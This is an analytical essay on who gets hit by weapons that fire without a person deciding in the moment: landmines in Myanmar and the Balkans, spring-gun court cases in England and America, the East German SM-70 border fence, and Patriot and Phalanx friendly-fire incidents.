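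In Myanmar's ongoing war, both the army and the militias fighting it are still laying mines. Nearly two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination, according to Moser-Puangsuwan. BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* reports that 86 per cent of the victims there in 2024 were civilians, and that anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of the casualties. That is about 1,350 of the country's 2,029 casualties. If BNI's figure covers the same types of mine as the global count, Myanmar accounted for nearly nine in ten of the world's casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines that year.

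Many of these people had never left. BNI's *Myanmar tops global casualty list from landmines and UXO* describes mines near army camps and checkpoints, and troops who force civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas. Civilians were already using the paths there when soldiers laid the mines, so the firing rule was wrong from the first day. Changed circumstances explain much of what happened in Syria but much less of what happened in Myanmar, where the main problem is that armed groups mine places where people live.

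### Thirty years and more

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists casualties in 2025 in both Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, fewer than ten in each, three decades after the wars there ended in 1995. The delay has to be estimated from the dates of the wars because the published figures don't include when each mine was laid. They also don't show whether the casualties were farmers, walkers or deminers. Croatia has since officially become free of mines after nearly 30 years of clearance, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

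Angola's civil war ended in 2002. In 2025, children made up 47 per cent of the country's casualties from mines and other leftover explosives, and all of them were born after the war. In Laos, where American bombing ended in 1973, the share was 48 per cent. Most of the explosives left in Laos are unexploded bombs rather than weapons set to guard an area. But the children killed or injured there were born more than thirty years after the bombing ended, so they could not remember which fields were hit.

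Unlike a gun, a mine can go off only once, so the mines left after thirty years tend to lie where hardly anyone has walked. Many years without an explosion can therefore be misleading, because people are again at risk once they have a reason to go there.

Mine clearance is slow. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 32 countries in the Mine Ban Treaty have clearance deadlines to meet, and 26 of them have been working to finish for 20 years or more.

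### Why children and farmers?

Explosive remnants are particularly dangerous to children. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, children are more likely than adults to handle explosives deliberately, out of curiosity or bravado or because they mistake them for toys. In 2024, boys made up 78 per cent of the child casualties whose sex was known.

Children make up a much smaller share of victims for mines than for explosive remnants. This may be because curiosity adds little to the risk from a buried mine, which a child can't pick up, and because adults cover more ground. A child who sets off a mine was probably just walking, and Arab News mentions children who were playing outdoors or accompanying relatives.

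Which adults cross contaminated ground depends on their work. In the preliminary data for 2025, men were 84 per cent of adult casualties in the 20 countries that recorded sex, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor attributes their greater risk to farming, herding and movement through contaminated areas. The people at risk in 2024 also included herb collectors in Iraq in spring, cashew pickers in Senegal, women gathering firewood and shea in remote parts of Benin, and scrap metal collectors in Afghanistan and Libya. A herder who crosses the same hillside every day has a very high rate of entry in the previous section's formula.

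Some people don't know about the danger. Returning families and migrants often lack local knowledge, so aid workers in Syria printed warnings on the bread packaging of bakeries that displaced people use. Local knowledge can also go out of date. In the Kurdistan region of Iraq, seasonal rains can unearth buried explosives, and the authorities send text-message warnings when that risk is high.

Others know the land is dangerous and enter it anyway. *Landmine Monitor 2025* describes residents who have no other land to farm and no safer route to school, and MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) also says economic pressure pushes people into contaminated areas. Five governments, including those of Afghanistan and Cambodia, have identified casualties who had received safety education before their accident. A warning is therefore sometimes not enough, but we can't tell from these cases whether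 the lessons work without knowing how many people had the same lessons and stayed safe.

### The military case for mines

Armies have a serious reason for accepting some of this risk. A minefield can delay an attack without hurting anyone, a benefit that casualty counts don't measure. Attackers who suspect mines must stop to clear a lane or go around, which gives the defenders time to bring up troops. That time matters most where a few soldiers hold a long border, such as Finland's border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

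Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing what The Express Tribune (2025) describes as mounting military threats from Russia. Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines and Finland plans to make a million from 2028, according to Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against mines.

The best recent evidence for the military value of mines comes from Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields did much to hold up the Ukrainian counter-offensive in the summer of 2023. But those fields combined anti-vehicle with anti-personnel mines, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones defended them. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the anti-personnel mines, which matters because the treaty leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. Supporters of anti-personnel mines argue that they stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle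 ones by hand.

Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, told the news agency NTB that anti-personnel mines have very limited use in modern warfare and hit almost only civilians. The claim about civilians relies on casualty data that miss most soldiers. Ukraine promised never to use these mines but, the campaign found, has used them anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have very limited use. Ukraine's army may overrate the mines, but it is fighting for the country's survival and has strong reason to care whether they work.

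The argument about time is stronger. Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor 2025*, warned in a press release (Landmine Monitor, 2025) that states which use mines may need decades and enormous resources to clear the land and help new victims. But a minefield is useful only while there is an attacker to delay. Mines are probably easiest to justify in a mapped field along a closed border watched by soldiers, because few civilians go there and the army knows where to look afterwards. Mines that destroy themselves after a set time are supposed to strengthen the case further.

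Much depends on whether a government would remove its mines once the threat had passed. The treaty's members destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines through land clearance in 2024. At that pace, removing 15 million would take about 140 years. Poland may never lay most of its mines, and good maps would speed up clearance. But a war that led Poland to lay them all could destroy the maps or move the front to places they don't cover.

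## Whom did spring guns and self-firing border fences hit?

Spring-gun victims who sued had to explain why they were near the gun, so court records include a detail that casualty tables for mines seldom do. In 1825 a nineteen-year-old called Bird went into a walled garden in the west of England to fetch a stray peafowl. Holbrook, who rented the garden, grew valuable tulips there, nearly a mile from his house. Thieves had recently taken more than £20 worth of flowers and roots, so he had set a spring gun among the beds, without putting up a notice. Its wires were visible from the garden wall, but Bird didn't see them. The gun wounded him severely above the knee, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students.

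Bird was clearly a bystander. Holbrook had set the gun against tulip thieves, and after a robbery it was natural to assume that the next person among the tulips would be another thief. The Court of Common Pleas found for Bird in *Bird v Holbrook* on 9 May 1828. Judge Burrough pointed out that Holbrook would have had no right even to detain Bird if he had been there, and said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

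### Does a warning shift the blame?

Eight years earlier, in Ilott v Wilkes (1820), another English court had ruled against a man who was badly wounded when he trod on a spring gun's wire while gathering nuts in a wood. He knew that the owner had hidden nine or ten of the guns there. Charles Tennyson, a member of Parliament who wanted to ban spring guns, read out long passages from the judges' opinions in 1825, which are preserved in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Justice Holroyd admitted that the maxim about acting indirectly had made him hesitate, but he decided that a trespasser who knows about the guns fires the shot himself. If the man had not known, Holroyd said, he would have been a mere instrument, and the shot would have been the act of whoever set the gun.

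Justice Best also argued that spring guns were necessary. A landowner who is present must first ask a trespasser to leave, then push him, then call for help, and may not use a dangerous weapon. An absent landowner can't fit his response to the trespasser's behaviour, so Best thought that only the terror of spring guns could protect his land. Tennyson objected that Best was excusing the guns by their worst feature, which was that they couldn't adjust how much force they used. Best also sat in Bird's case, by then as chief justice. The two results are consistent if liability depends only on whether the victim had notice.

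The argument that a warned person accepts the risk has some force, because a man who goes for nuts in a wood he knows is full of guns has made a choice that Bird never made. Judge Sherman of Connecticut gave the fullest reply in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a case about a man who gave notice and then put out poison for his neighbour's fowls. Sherman answered that the trespasser chooses to trespass and hopes not to be shot, while the man who sets the gun intends the shooting and arranges it. If the owner of a hundred-acre field announced that he would be there at a certain hour and would fire on anyone who came in, nobody would think the announcement gave him the right to fire. Sherman saw no reason why he should gain that right by setting a gun and going home.

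Holroyd had conceded that an owner would be responsible if he stood by and let the gun go off when he could have prevented it. On that view, the owner improves his legal position by leaving. Sherman also imagined a neighbour who has a right of way across the field, knows about the gun, and sets it off. English law would hold the owner liable, although the neighbour trips the wire just as a trespasser would. The difference is that the trespasser has no right to be there, but trespass alone had never justified shooting anyone.

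Warnings can also fail when a stranger crosses the boundary between two notice boards, arrives at night, or cannot read. Tennyson noted that strangers are in the most danger because people living nearby soon learn where the guns are.

### The victims Parliament heard about

According to Hansard, Lord Suffield gave the House of Lords some recent examples in April 1827. A Warwickshire gamekeeper's own spring gun had shot him. Another gun had shot a farm boy in the middle of the day when he went into a wood to drive out some sheep. Suffield had also heard the day before of a gentleman who had shot his own father. He estimated that at least nine in ten victims were innocent, and perhaps ninety-nine in a hundred. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, had told the Commons in March, also according to Hansard, that poachers seldom or never suffered and that the guns mostly hit innocent people or the keepers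 themselves. Peel's opinion deserves some weight because he supported the ban reluctantly, fearing that it would increase crime.

Charles Barclay, another member, had set guns on his own land. The first person to touch a wire was his under-keeper, who had watched the guns being loaded and so had as much warning as anyone could have. He forgot about them while chasing a woodcock. The gun went off, and he fell and lay still, expecting to die. He was unhurt, because Barclay always had his head keeper secretly take the shot out. The next person to set off a gun was his wood-keeper, who trod on a wire by accident.

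Keepers and farm boys were probably hit so often because they were in the woods every day, while poachers came only now and then and watched for wires. Nobody kept a count, and wounded poachers, unlike wounded keepers, had good reason to hide their injuries, so Suffield's figure of ninety-nine in a hundred is a campaigner's guess. Barclay said he had never known a spring gun to wound a poacher, though poachers frequented woods where guns were set, but his own guns couldn't have wounded anybody. These stories are good evidence of how a gun came to hit the wrong person, but not of how often it happened.

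Defenders of spring guns also offered anecdotes. Lord Wharncliffe said that poachers had murdered one of his keepers before he used spring guns, and that he had had no fights with them since. Colonel French described Irish plantations where gangs of one or two hundred people had destroyed most of the young trees until the owners set guns. Suffield believed instead that spring guns had led keepers and poachers to shoot each other rather than fight with sticks. None of them could separate the effect of the guns from other differences between estates.

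According to Hansard, one opponent of the ban said that the guns were there to deter theft, a purpose "as completely obtained by hitting an innocent man as a guilty one". The argument is brutal but consistent if fear is all that matters. But Sir John Shelley, who also opposed the ban, had found that he didn't need to hit anyone. He never set a gun, but put up a board saying that he had. Peel told him that he could keep using the board after the ban.

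The bill at first covered only woods and plantations. According to Hansard, several peers objected that this would seem to make the guns lawful everywhere else, and the Lords extended the ban to all property except houses. The Spring Guns Act became law in 1827, too late to apply to Bird's accident. Sherman, writing in Connecticut thirteen years later, seems not to have known about it, since he treats Ilott v Wilkes as binding in England.

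Parliament re-enacted the ban in the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which is still in force. It allows a spring gun only inside a dwelling house, to protect it between sunset and sunrise. Anyone who takes over a property and knowingly leaves a previous occupier's gun set is treated as having set it himself. Prosecutors rarely use the law, but in *Cockburn, R v* (2008) the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for a spiked trap in a shed. In July 2006, an army officer making a lawful search had pushed the shed door open, and the trap struck his forearm, which he had put in front of his face.

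### An empty farmhouse in Iowa

Bertha and Edward Briney owned a farmhouse in Iowa. Nobody had lived there for years, and people had been breaking in for a decade. In June 1967 the Brineys set a shotgun in a bedroom to fire when someone opened the door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station and thought the house was abandoned, came with a friend to steal old bottles and fruit jars. The shot blew away much of his lower right leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital.

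Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), where Chief Justice Moore relied on a rule found throughout American textbooks. The law values human life above property, so an owner may not shoot a thief merely to save some jars, whether in person or by leaving a machine to do it. The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun could be justified only against someone who was committing a violent felony, committing a felony punishable by death, or endangering human life.

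Katko was the sort of person the gun was meant for, so the ruling goes further than the one in Bird's case by protecting even the intended target. Justice Larson dissented. The Brineys had said they only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought the jury should have been asked whether they meant to injure anyone. Lowering the gun suggests they didn't want to kill, but if they only wanted to frighten people, it is hard to see why they needed a loaded shell or had to aim at anyone's legs. The question now matters less in Iowa, because the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun anywhere if it is meant for a person to set off and can cause serious injury.

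The rule that an owner may do by device only what he could do in person has a gap, because whether he has done wrong depends on who happens to open the door. If an armed man broke in to murder someone, the owner might be allowed to shoot him, so the rule would also allow a spring gun that would have fired just the same at a child.

In 1974, the Supreme Court of California reasoned that a person who is present may realise that deadly force isn't necessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". The court named children, firemen and policemen among those at risk. In Bishop v State (1987), a Georgia man who was worried about break-ins set a gun in his trailer home, and it killed an acquaintance who came in. Casebriefs, a website of case summaries, reports that the court upheld his murder conviction because he could not have justified firing the gun himself, and because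 such devices endanger the lives of children and rescuers.

The older American cases don't fit Suffield's estimate very well. The opinion in Katko's case cites six criminal prosecutions over set guns. The victims were a melon thief, two people who had broken into empty buildings, a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop, a boy at the window of a chilli stand, and someone killed by a gun in a trunk, whom the opinion doesn't describe. Six cases chosen to illustrate a point of law can't give a rate either. But there is good reason to expect the two countries' stories to differ, because the base rate of intended targets is much higher behind a locked door than in a wood. Keepers, farm boys and people looking for nuts all have some reason to be in a wood, whereas most people who force their way into a boarded-up cabin are burglars.

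### A shed in Illinois

William Wasmund left a shotgun in the shed at his burned-out, unoccupied house in southern Illinois, rigged to fire at whoever opened the door. On 16 September 2018 it killed Jeffery Spicer, who had apparently broken the lock. A neighbour, Jason Stegle, found the body, and the police called in bomb squads before anyone would go inside. Justice Moore's opinion in *People v. Wasmund* (2022) records that Stegle was also a volunteer firefighter who had twice answered fire calls at the property. If there had been another fire while the gun was set, he or a colleague might well have opened the shed.

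At the trial Wasmund's lawyer argued that Spicer had ignored signs telling him to keep out. "Those are the acts that caused his death," he told the jury, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois man with trick gun gets 30-year prison sentence*. Holroyd made almost the same argument in 1820, but the jury convicted Wasmund of first-degree murder. The appeal court upheld the verdict mainly because Wasmund could have protected the shed without lethal force, according to the ABA Journal's *Murder conviction upheld for man who rigged shotgun booby trap*. There was no evidence that he had tried an alarm, a camera or even a motion-detecting light.

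Wasmund told detectives that there was nothing left in the shed to steal, that he hadn't been to the property since August, and that it was in foreclosure. Because of the foreclosure, a bank's agent or a new owner might have been the next to open the door. Spicer was probably a burglar, not a bystander, but his death shows that an owner can leave a gun set long after the property it protects has gone.

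### The fence between the two Germanies

East Germany used the same idea along its border with West Germany. From 1970 its border troops fitted the fence with the SM-70, a fragmentation mine that went off when someone disturbed a wire. They eventually had about 60,000 of them on more than 400 kilometres of fence. The mines were meant to stop East Germans from leaving. In the 1990s, members of the country's National Defence Council stood trial in Berlin over deaths that included those of four men hit by SM-70s as they tried to escape: Hans-Friedrich Franck in 1973, Wolfgang Vogler in 1974, Wolfgang Bothe in 1980 and Frank Mater in 1984.

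None of the four was a bystander like Bird. Ordinary East Germans couldn't enter the border strip freely, so most people who reached the fence, other than the guards, were trying to get out. The device was quite accurate at hitting its intended targets, but they were civilians leaving their own country, and a more accurate device would only have killed more of them. A low rate of mistakes counts in favour of a guard weapon only if it is right to shoot the intended targets.

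Birds, deer, wind and snow also set off the SM-70. The border troops added a wire for birds to perch on, which may have helped with birds but not with deer or snow. The wire also did nothing to distinguish a person who was escaping from one who had come near the fence for another reason.

False triggers also confused the record of who had died. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) describes nearly five years of research into 1,492 suspected deaths. Jochen Staadt, one of the project's leaders, said that animals and even the weather often set off the mines buried along the border. West German officials who heard explosions or shots sometimes reported escape attempts that never happened, and some of the shots came from hunters. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, deliberately added to the confusion. On stretches with no mines, its men set off practice explosives, cried for help and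 had an ambulance drive up so that people nearby would believe the ground was mined.

The researchers counted 327 victims of the border regime between 1949 and 1989. These include 44 suicides among border police and guards, and 21 deaths with a looser connection to the border, such as executions in Moscow (the published list for this group adds up to 23). Without these two groups the total is 262, a count comparable in method to those of deaths at the Berlin Wall. German journalists and historians have since challenged some of the cases, largely over who should count as a victim.

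Guard weapons caused a minority of the deaths. Investigators preparing criminal cases after reunification attributed 128 deaths on this border to violence by East German forces, including 33 to mines. The 33 include deaths from both buried mines and fragmentation mines such as the SM-70, so the SM-70 alone must have killed fewer. Most of the other deaths were presumably shootings. Human guards also shot dead eight of their own colleagues after mistaking them for refugees.

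Of the 238 people who died in the border area, other than guards on duty, 42 (about 18 per cent) were not trying to flee. That percentage isn't an error rate for the mines, because the 42 deaths include shootings and accidents. In one mine death the study describes, an 81-year-old farmer from the western side wandered into a minefield by mistake in June 1967, three years before the first SM-70. Mines tore off both his legs, and he took more than three hours to bleed to death. An East German army doctor watched him die but didn't dare to enter the minefield.

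East Germany removed the last SM-70s by the end of November 1984. Over the previous two years, it had received large bank loans guaranteed by the West German government. The border stayed closed, and until 1989 guards kept shooting at people who tried to cross it.

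## Why have air defences that fire automatically hit the wrong targets?

Landowners set spring guns because they couldn't stand in the wood all night, whereas navies use automatic guns because even an alert sailor can be too slow. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The captain said afterwards that he had no time to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Stark carried an automatic gun, the Phalanx, but nobody had expected an attack, and it was on standby.

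The Phalanx starts precise tracking at about 8 kilometres and opens fire at about 2. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 6 kilometres in between in 20 seconds and the last 2 in less than 7. At twice the speed of sound, it covers the same distances in about 9 seconds and 3 seconds. Missiles and drones still get this close. In January 2024 the Phalanx on USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired it. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) reports that in June 2025, off Israel, a drone came too close for USS Thomas Hudner to use its missiles, so the ship fired its deck gun instead.

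Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a missile for the weapon to fire within those few seconds. The Phalanx only compares an object's movement with preset limits. Patriot, a mobile American missile system that protects troops and bases, sorts objects into more classes, based on their flight path and whether they respond to its identity query. MIT Technology Review describes computers that distinguish several types of missile, predict where each will land, and display the results to the crew as icons. The crew therefore sees a symbol for the class the software has assigned, not the object itself.

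### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of an American Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. These missiles home in on radar transmitters, including Patriot's own. The system sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, instantly killing both of the Tornado's airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

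The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry traced the mistake first to the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like a mine set for 10 kilograms, Patriot had a target profile crude enough to include things it was not meant to hit.

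Identification failed in both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment for answering the encrypted query had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found the equipment working before the engines started. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributing cause, though the code could have helped only if that part of the Tornado's equipment still worked. Under Patriot's rule, a missing reply was one of the signs of a hostile missile.

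The army had also trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had covered threats in general, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on how to recognise a false alarm. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, so they had a strong reason not to wait.

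The Patriot crew also knew less than other units about what was in the air. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado's crew were following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

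This was a misfit in the sense used earlier, but it also involved a real malfunction. Patriot's software responded to an unanswered query and a descending track as its programmers had intended. The shootdown happened because of both that response and a broken part on the aircraft.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In April 2003 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Nobody died in a third incident. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

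The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined all three. It reported that Patriot had classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as an attacking ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the other. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not identify who or what gave the final command to fire at the F/A-18. The board also acknowledged that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

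The summary is much clearer about the general problem. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

This is the same effect as in the invented figures for the village road, but with far smaller error rates. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to make the mistake, and the crews and software together would have made it about once in 1.2 million chances. No battery could watch the whole sky, so the real number of chances was lower, but the board puts the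 possible observations in the millions.

The Patriots' targets in these engagements were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles into the same air traffic and the Patriots had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the friendly share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The percentage therefore depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on how well the system avoids friendly aircraft.

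The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were firing at a missile, because their screen showed one, so an order never to fire at aircraft would not have saved it. Patriot had no air-defence role in that war, only missile defence and self-defence. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. He told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition ruled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. This base-rate argument is hard to answer as a criticism of the overall arrangement, but it doesn't describe the crew's decision.

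The case better fits Coyle's other suggestion, that a system which can't tell a missile from an aeroplane needs stricter rules for firing. There were few missiles and many aircraft in the air, so the rules could have required more evidence before anyone treated a missile symbol as a missile.

The identification equipment should have made up for some of this. But the Defense Science Board found that it "performed very poorly" across the force, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix the problem. The Tornado's silent transponder was therefore hardly an isolated failure. The board also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships shared far less information than people usually assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

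### Accidents with the Phalanx

On 11 October 1989 (13 October in some later accounts), the American cargo ship USS El Paso was practising with its Phalanx gun against a target drone, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, but as the drone fell towards the sea, the system still classified it as a threat and fired at it again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, another ship in the exercise, killing the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

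In one sense the gun had the right target, because a falling drone may still be closing on the ship at a speed within the preset limits. Those limits concern only the target's movement. They do not distinguish an attacking missile from a wreck or take account of what lies behind the target. Phalanx rounds can travel about 5.5 kilometres, more than three times the gun's effective range, and warships often sail less than 5.5 kilometres apart.

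Much the same thing happened in combat on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq fired two missiles towards a group of ships, and the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. This was a sensible way to protect Missouri, but it created a false target for the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett. The gun was set to acquire targets automatically, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer dealt with the missiles.

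The third accident happened on 4 June 1996, in the Pacific some 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at with its Phalanx. The exercise was meant to test how fast the ship could respond, and the target was made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun could lock on more easily, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The weather was clear, but the gun shot down the Intruder instead. Both airmen ejected, and Yugiri picked them up. Neither was seriously hurt, and a Japanese admiral later apologised in person to the pilot's wife, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pilot’s Wife Gets Japanese Apology* reported.

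An investigation found that Yugiri's gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire while the Intruder was still in the zone where the gun could engage it. A Japanese navy official had at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Accounts differ on whether the gun locked on to the aircraft from the start or picked up the target first and then followed the tow cable to the aircraft.

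In this case an officer gave the order to fire, but the gun then found its own target. He assumed that only the intended target would be in range, which was false when he gave the order but would have been true a little later. With a mine, the same kind of assumption may be true at first and become false only years later.

### Lohatla and USS Vincennes

In October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. Writers on armed robots often mention the accident. Reports at the time described a malfunction. If they were right, the gun failed mechanically, as in the short circuit on the empty road, rather than selecting the wrong target, as in the Tornado case. The soldiers hadn't entered a guarded zone or matched a profile, so a better firing rule wouldn't have saved them. Sounder machinery or keeping people out of the gun's reach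 might have. Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about how automatic weapons choose their targets.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Vincennes had one of the most advanced air-defence computers of its day, but people made the decision to fire. The ship's system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

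The crew of the USS Vincennes had been expecting trouble. The US Navy's investigation, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655*, describes intelligence warnings of an unusual attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 took off from, and the day before the shootdown, another American ship had warned off an F-14 that seemed threatening. The Stark disaster had happened in the same waters only a year earlier, and no captain would have wanted to be the next to fire too late.

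The Patriot shootdowns and the Phalanx accident on Iwo Jima killed four people between them. The crew's decision to fire aboard Vincennes killed seventy times as many, mainly because the aircraft was an airliner. A single event can't show that crews are generally worse than software, but it does show that automatic fire isn't the whole problem. In both the Vincennes and Tornado cases, people who expected an attack mistook a civilian or friendly aircraft for part of it. The Vincennes crew did so despite what their instruments showed, while the Patriot crew did so because of what theirs showed, so it is hard to give crews one general instruction about how far to believe the screen.

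### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry made twelve recommendations, and the commander who reviewed it added more. Every aircraft was to have its identification equipment tested after take-off by sending it a query and checking the reply, since a check on the ground had missed the Tornado's fault. The cockpit warning was to come on for every kind of failure. Planners were to coordinate the use of airspace more closely with the people running operations. Britain was making these changes by May 2004.

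Britain's response dealt mostly with the Tornado's part in the accident. The US Army was responsible for the classification criteria and firing doctrine, so on those Britain could only pass on its report and have its liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

The Defense Science Board wanted the United States to repair the identification system, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and connect the various air defences properly. For Patriot, it recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. It also placed some hope in a successor called MEADS, whose three radars per battery would cover all directions. MEADS was to replace Patriot by about 2015, but the United States pulled out of the programme before that could happen.

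Giving operators more control conflicts with the reason for automating, because a crew that had to approve every shot would be overwhelmed by dozens of missiles at once. With only nine missiles in a month, the crew would have time to check each one carefully. The board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriots fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, so a battery may need both automatic firing and crew approval on the same day. Somebody would then have to notice when to switch between them, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was poorly placed to do so.

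After the 1996 accident, American and Japanese officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition until the investigation was complete. From 1999 a new version of the Phalanx came with a heat-sensing camera that lets an operator see and identify a target. The US Navy has since fitted this version throughout its fleet. It was designed mainly to deal with small boats and slow aircraft, but the camera would also help an operator who had time to tell a towing aircraft from what it is towing.

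### Lives saved and lives lost

Defenders of automatic fire can point out that the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were assigned to protect. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". The ballistic missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces. The attack on the Stark shows how much harm two missiles can do to a ship that doesn't fire. If one of the nine had hit a crowded camp, it could have killed far more people than the three airmen who died. On those figures, having Patriots in Kuwait and Iraq was almost certainly better than having none.

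The British inquiry criticised Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, not the decision to have a missile defence. Patriot fired on the Tornado under those criteria, and its nine successes don't support them because all nine were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no anti-radiation missile fired by Iraq. If Iraq fired none, the broad criteria saved nobody in that war and led to two deaths. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the part of the system that misidentified it also stopped the nine missiles, and a stricter setting might have let one through.

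Whether errors count as few also depends on what they are divided by. The relevant risk for a pilot about to take off is one in 20,500 per flight, which is small by the standards of war. But when an officer has to decide whether to believe the next missile symbol, two in eleven is closer to the relevant figure, and that is far too high to ignore. The Tornado was also the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war, so allied missiles turned out to be more dangerous to British crews than Iraqi ones.

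Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights are too few to measure the risk well. If such events happen independently, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 7 shootdowns per 41,000 flights.

Better data would have to include cases in which the weapon did not fire. A useful record would list every object that the system classified as hostile, what it turned out to be, which mode the weapon was in, and whether a person intervened. It would also count the friendly and civilian aircraft that passed through the zone, and estimate what each intercepted missile would have hit. Near misses matter most, because there should be many more of them than shootdowns, and investigators could use them to find a bad rule sooner.

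Running the recorded radar tracks from 2003 through tighter criteria would be the best test of the British criticism. If the software still identified all nine missiles and no longer classified the two aircraft as missiles, the broad rule led to three deaths without any benefit. If it missed some of the nine, the army faced a trade-off, and the argument would then depend on how many people the missed missiles would have killed.

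## Does a human operator prevent these deaths?

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. A soldier operating a gun beside a fence usually has longer, and his camera shows him a person. Manufacturers and armies often point to this soldier when critics worry about armed machines. For example, Israel National News' *Three hours in the air, 200 bullets* (October 2026) reported that Israel Aerospace Industries and the gunmaker SIG Sauer had tested a drone with a machine gun while "maintaining human control over engagement decisions".

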